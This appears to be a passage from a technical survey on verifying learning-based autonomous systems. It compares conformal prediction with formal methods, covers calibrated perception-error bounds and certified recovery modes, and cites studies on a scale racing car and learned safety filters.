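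### Statistical and formal guarantees

A formal method such as theorem proving or reachability analysis covers every behaviour of a mathematical model. Lindemann and colleagues argue for conformal prediction because formal methods require too much computation for systems with large neural networks, whereas conformal calculations are fast enough to run during operation, whatever the size of the network. They compare methods by how well each scales and how much it can verify, and recommend combining checks before deployment with checks during operation.

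Worst-case analysis of a camera-based system also needs a model of how the world produces an image, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Simple optical models leave out much of what real sensors record, such as stray reflections. A learned image generator can include more, but then the proof is about the generator, which may not match the real world. An analyst can instead assume a limit on the perception error, but nothing guarantees that a limit picked by hand will hold.

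They therefore calibrate the perception error on recorded runs and use formal analysis for the parts with known equations. This gives a set of states that contains the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. They applied the method to a one-tenth-scale model racing car that steers by laser scanner. The conclusion is only as certain as the calibrated error bound, so if the bound holds for 95 percent of runs, the conclusion holds for 95 percent too.

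The case for worst-case bounds is strongest where sampling can't provide the evidence. A proof can cover a one-in-a-billion event without a billion hours of recordings, and it can cover an attacker who chooses the worst input. CertVLA's attack-erasure theorem covers attackers who use patches, which no number of clean runs could do. But the theorem depends on assumptions. It may not apply if a patch is larger than the masks or a motor is weaker than modeled, and its proof doesn't give the probability of either.

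Engineers can leave a learned controller uncertified if they can prove enough about its fallback. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) does this by certifying a trusted recovery mode and calculating when to switch to it. This seems the most promising way to divide the work, because a recovery mode can be simple enough to analyse. A calibrated threshold can then determine how often the system interrupts its work, and an error in the threshold will more often waste time than compromise safety. However, the fallback may also have to be learned, and learned safety filters inevitably make errors. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use conformal methods to adjust such filters during operation.

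Even a simple recovery mode depends on the positions of objects. Joint sensors can measure a robot arm's own position but not the position of a glass. A proof that the arm can always stop before it hits the glass therefore needs a bound on the error in the position estimated from camera images. When a neural network makes that estimate, the bound usually comes from a sample of runs.
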